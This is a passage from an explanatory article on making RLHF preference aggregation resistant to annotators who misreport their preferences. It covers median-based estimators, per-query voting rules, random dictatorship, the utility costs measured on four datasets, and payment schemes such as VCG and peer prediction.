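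### Taking a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by restricting which policies are possible. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood. The result is an estimate of that person's feature weights (the "MLE" in the name).
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that could plausibly have produced those labels. The set shrinks as the annotator labels more comparisons.
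3. Take one weight vector from each annotator's set and find the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable candidate median, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step stops the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it.

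The median makes exaggeration useless in the previous section's example. There, ten honest annotators put a weight of 1 on the first feature, and an eleventh changed the winner by falsely reporting a weight of 10 on the third. The reports on the third feature are ten zeros and a 10, so their median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the false report were 10,000. The median weight on the first feature is 1, and response *a* wins, as it should.

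This protection requires the median to be one of the reported numbers. With an even number of annotators, the usual median averages the two middle values, so an annotator can again gain by exaggerating. If two annotators have weights of 1 and −2 on a feature, the average is −0.5, and the first can make it positive by reporting 3. A developer can avoid this by always taking the lower of the two middle values.

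### Why the policies have to form a box

The guarantee depends on what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. Every policy produces an average level of each feature, and the assumption is that the achievable combinations of these levels form a box. With two features, this means any achievable level of the first can be combined with any achievable level of the second.

In a box, the best policy pushes each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. Because only the sign of the median matters, an annotator who likes a feature gains nothing by overstating how much, and pretending to dislike it can only push the policy the wrong way. If the developer knew the exact reported weights, the method would be exactly strategyproof and would amount to a majority vote on each feature.

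Outside a box, the sizes of the weights also matter. Suppose the only responses are *a*, with features (0.5, 0.5), and *b*, with features (0.75, 0). Three annotators have weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (3, 1). The median weights are (1, 1), so *a* wins 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator reports (3, 0), the medians become (3, 1) and *b* wins 2.25 to 2. This raises the first annotator's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

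The assumption also explains why this method doesn't contradict the 1/*k* bound. In the proof of that bound, each feature is the probability of one response. The probabilities add up to one, so more of one feature means less of another, and the policies don't form a box.

Real text often doesn't fit the assumption either, because an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy causes a similar problem. Under that penalty, a larger median weight moves the policy further, so an annotator who wants more of a feature can gain by overstating its weight.

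### The two error bounds

With real labels, the developer has only estimates of the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator and *c* is a constant. The number κᵢ is large when annotator *i*'s comparisons reveal little about some features that a policy could produce. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

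Sampling error leaves some incentive to lie. Someone with a weak preference for a feature may appear by chance to dislike it, and can guard against this by labelling as if the preference were stronger. The paper argues that this exaggeration does not lower average utility, since it only makes the sign of a real preference clearer.

The second bound limits how far average utility can fall below the best possible level when everyone is honest:

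$$c_1 \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c_2\, k\, \kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second is the loss from estimating the weights. Here κ\* depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, but the incentive bound needs coverage of every policy because a lie might lead to any of them.

Because of the factor *k* in the second term, larger panels need more comparisons from each annotator. Ignoring logarithms, if the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same, which is eight times as many in total.

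The first term vanishes as the number of annotators grows only if the median weight approaches the average weight. Suppose 40% of annotators have a weight of 4 on some feature and 60% have a weight of −2, as in the opening example on strength of preference. The average is 0.4 and the median is −2, however many annotators there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the method sets it to −1, which gives an average utility of −0.4, while setting it to 1 would give 0.4. The published proof that the term vanishes bounds the chance that one annotator's weight lies above the average and treats that chance as well below one half, which fails for lopsided populations. The result holds if weights are spread symmetrically around their average. Otherwise the method overrides minorities with strong preferences, as majority rule does.

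### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the estimation problem by assuming that participants report their weights directly. In their setting, each query to the deployed model has two possible responses. For query *q*, the vector α_q is the difference between the two responses' features. A model with weights θ gives the first response with probability σ(θ · α_q).

They summarise the model's behaviour by its impact vector:

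$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\alpha_q\big(\sigma(\theta \cdot \alpha_q) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

The model's impact, ψ(θ), is the average amount of each feature it delivers, minus the average from choosing each response by coin toss. Participant *i*'s gain over the coin toss is θᵢ · ψ(θ). Suppose two queries are equally common, and the first response's features minus the second's are (1, 0) for one query and (0, 1) for the other. A model that always gives the first response has an impact of (0.25, 0.25), and a participant with weights (2, −1) gains 0.25 from it.

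A simple family of rules is strategyproof in this setting. On each query, the rule counts how many participants prefer each response and uses the counts to set the probability of giving the first response, which must never fall as that response gains votes. If everyone prefers the same response, the rule must always give it. Majority voting and answering in proportion to the votes both meet these conditions.

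A participant's gain is a sum over queries, and on each query a vote can only help the response it supports. Exaggeration has no effect because the rule uses only the direction of each preference. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people may have any preferences over the final outcomes, but a linear participant cannot, for instance, want one query answered a certain way only if another is answered that way too.

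### A lottery over annotators inside one model

Answering in proportion to the votes has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, which draws a participant at random for each query and answers as that person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can usually have exactly the same impact as a set of separate models, one for each participant, and can come as close as one likes in the remaining cases.

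In the running example, suppose the queries are A or B, A or C, and B or C, all equally common, and each response has its own feature. A random dictatorship picks the first-named response 60%, 60% and 100% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same five annotators picks it 42%, 78% and 82% of the time. The probabilities differ on every query, but each response's overall win rate is the same under both rules, so each participant's average utility is too.

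A participant's chance of selection must not depend on what they report. Someone who can double their chance by opening a second account has a reason to do so, even though they have no reason to lie.

The lottery can fall far short of the best possible gain. In the example where 40% of people value A above B by 4 and 60% value B above A by 2, always giving A would gain an average of 0.2 over a coin toss. The lottery gives A only 40% of the time, so its average gain is −0.04, which is worse than the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed chances of selection, there are populations in which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain.

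This is worse than 1/*k* because the measure is different. If everyone's favourite is worth 1 and no response is worth less than 0, a randomly drawn annotator's favourite always gives a total of at least 1. No response can give more than *k*, so choosing this way achieves at least 1/*k* of the best total. This guarantee no longer holds if some people can care far more than others, or if we count only the gain over a coin toss.

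### Why pooled RLHF can look strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels becomes strategyproof as annotators' labels become free of random error. This is compatible with the earlier finding that reward learning follows the Borda count and rewards burying, because the two results concern different ways of using the fitted scores.

In the running example, suppose two supporters of A falsely report that they prefer C to B. Both value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0.

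| What the developer deploys | Honest labels | With two false reports | Utility to each liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring response | B | A | Rises from 1 to 2 |
| A model that answers two-way queries | A over B 42%, A over C 78%, B over C 82% | 57%, 63%, 57% | Falls from 1.27 to 1.13 |

In the second row, the liars gain on queries between A and B but lose more on the other two pairs. Their average utility changes by the same amount as if the model had followed the vote shares exactly. The lie changes only the vote share for B against C, and moves it against their true preference, so it would hurt anyone who prefers B to C, even slightly.

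The result requires that queries in deployment match those in training and that the model choose between two responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. A policy trained with β = 1 does the latter if its reference policy produces only those two responses, each equally often. A smaller β pushes the policy towards the top-scoring response, so burying can become advantageous again.

With more than two responses to choose from, people can again gain by burying, even when β = 1. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, the two false reports raise A's probability from 38% to 43%, lower B's from 51% to 33% and raise C's from 11% to 25%. The liars gain if B's value to them is less than about a quarter of the way from C's to A's. Language models choose among a vast number of possible responses, so the strategyproofness result has little bearing on a chatbot that writes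 its own answers.

The result also fails when labels are noisy. Annotators can then exaggerate by choosing their preferred response more consistently than they honestly would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no best lie, because a stronger exaggeration is always slightly better. This lie is hard to condemn, though, because the annotator always reports the response they really prefer.

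### The cost on four datasets

To measure how much utility a random dictatorship loses on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from their choices and treated the estimates as true. They compared an equal-chance lottery with the model that maximises average utility. That model improves on a coin toss, and the loss below is the share of this improvement that is missing under the lottery. The average majority margin is the mean lead of the more popular response, and the last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices that were not used to estimate them.

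| Dataset | Loss | Average majority margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food charity | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The language-model data come from 2,387 annotators who each made at least 20 comparisons. The lottery lost much less on these datasets than it can in the worst case, and the loss was smaller where people agreed more. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered. Some annotators of language-model responses still did worse under the lottery than under a coin toss. Some also did worse than a coin toss under pooled RLHF and under the model that maximised average utility.

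The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. In a check on 200 participants, the fitted weights had a worse logarithmic score on new choices than assigning each option a probability of 50%. Some of the apparent disagreement, and therefore some of the loss, may be estimation error.

A strategyproof rule can lose less than this. The paper measured only the lottery, but a majority vote on each query is also strategyproof, and it gives the answer with the highest average utility if everyone cares equally about the query. Pooled RLHF with noiseless labels has the same impact as the lottery, so a developer who already deploys such a model would lose nothing further by switching to the lottery.

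### Paying for honesty

All the rules so far are designed to make lying useless, but a developer can also make it expensive with payments. The classic scheme, VCG (named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves), picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others.

In the example with eleven annotators, *a* wins with or without any one honest annotator, so nobody pays. If the eleventh annotator lies and *b* wins, the other ten lose 9.9 between them, so the liar would have to pay 9.9 for a gain of 0.1. The developer gets the outcome with the highest total value, and the 1/*k* bound no longer applies because it assumes no payments.

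Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several papers that apply payments of this kind to RLHF. In one, *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* by Sun and colleagues (2024), several clients each report a reward model and a provider trains one language model for all of them. Payments suit that setting because the clients are already customers.

Payments cannot induce honest reporting under every rule. An and Du recount the general condition a rule must meet, called cyclic monotonicity. A participant may have any of several sets of preferences, and the rule assigns an outcome to each. Reassigning those outcomes in a circle, so that each set of preferences gets the outcome meant for the next, must never raise the total value.

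The Borda count fails this condition. In the running example, suppose another supporter of A has already buried B and ties go to B. With the others' reports unchanged, an annotator who ranks A, B, C gets B, and one who ranks A, C, B gets A.

- Someone who values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0 would bury B unless getting A cost at least 0.9 more than getting B.
- Someone who values A at 1, C at 0.95 and B at 0.9 would falsely rank B second unless getting A cost at most 0.1 more.

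No price satisfies both conditions, so a developer who wants to pay for honesty also has to replace the Borda count, for instance with a rule that maximises total reported value.

VCG is vulnerable to collusion. If two annotators both tell the eleventh annotator's lie, *b* wins and would still win if one of them stayed away, so neither pays anything. The coordinate-wise median resists this pair, because ten of the twelve reports on the third feature are still zero. VCG also measures strength of preference by willingness to pay, which gives rich participants more influence. Honest people sometimes have to pay when a contest is close, although a developer could offset this with a wage that doesn't depend on the labels.

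The payments may also be hard to calculate. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much each annotator's participation helps or harms each other annotator, which they describe as the counterpart of a VCG charge. To test reliability, they split each person's data in half and estimated the effects from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, where each person had made about 480 comparisons, but only 0.39 for language-model responses, where each had made about 57. Charges based on the individual estimates would be largely noise, though a charge that adds up many such effects could be more reliable.

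Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays annotators according to how their answers compare with other people's, so it needs no correct answer to check against. The crudest version pays for agreement, which encourages conformity. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A. Those who prefer B treat their own reaction as some evidence of how others react, but still expect a random colleague to agree with them only 40% of the time. They expect to be paid 60% of the time if they say A and 40% if they say B, so they would say A.

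One correction is to divide the payment for agreement by the answer's share, so that agreeing on a less common answer pays more. Agreement on A then pays 1/0.7 and agreement on B pays 1/0.3. A supporter of B expects 1.33 from an honest answer and 0.86 from a false one, and supporters of A also expect more from answering honestly. But if the shares come from past data and everyone arranges to say A, each person earns 1.43, which is more than either group expects when everyone is honest.

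The two approaches address different motives. Peer prediction can reward contractors for reading carefully, since they mostly care about their pay, and it requires only second labels on some comparisons. It does little to stop misreporting by people who care about how the model behaves, unless the payment exceeds what they hope to gain. VCG addresses that motive, but it requires people to put a price on the model's behaviour and agree to be charged, which is hard to imagine for ordinary users. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments often impractical. They also describe a method by Hao and Duan that uses influence instead of money, giving more weight over time to the annotators who prove most accurate. That works for factual questions, but not where people want different things, because their preferences can't be ranked by accuracy.
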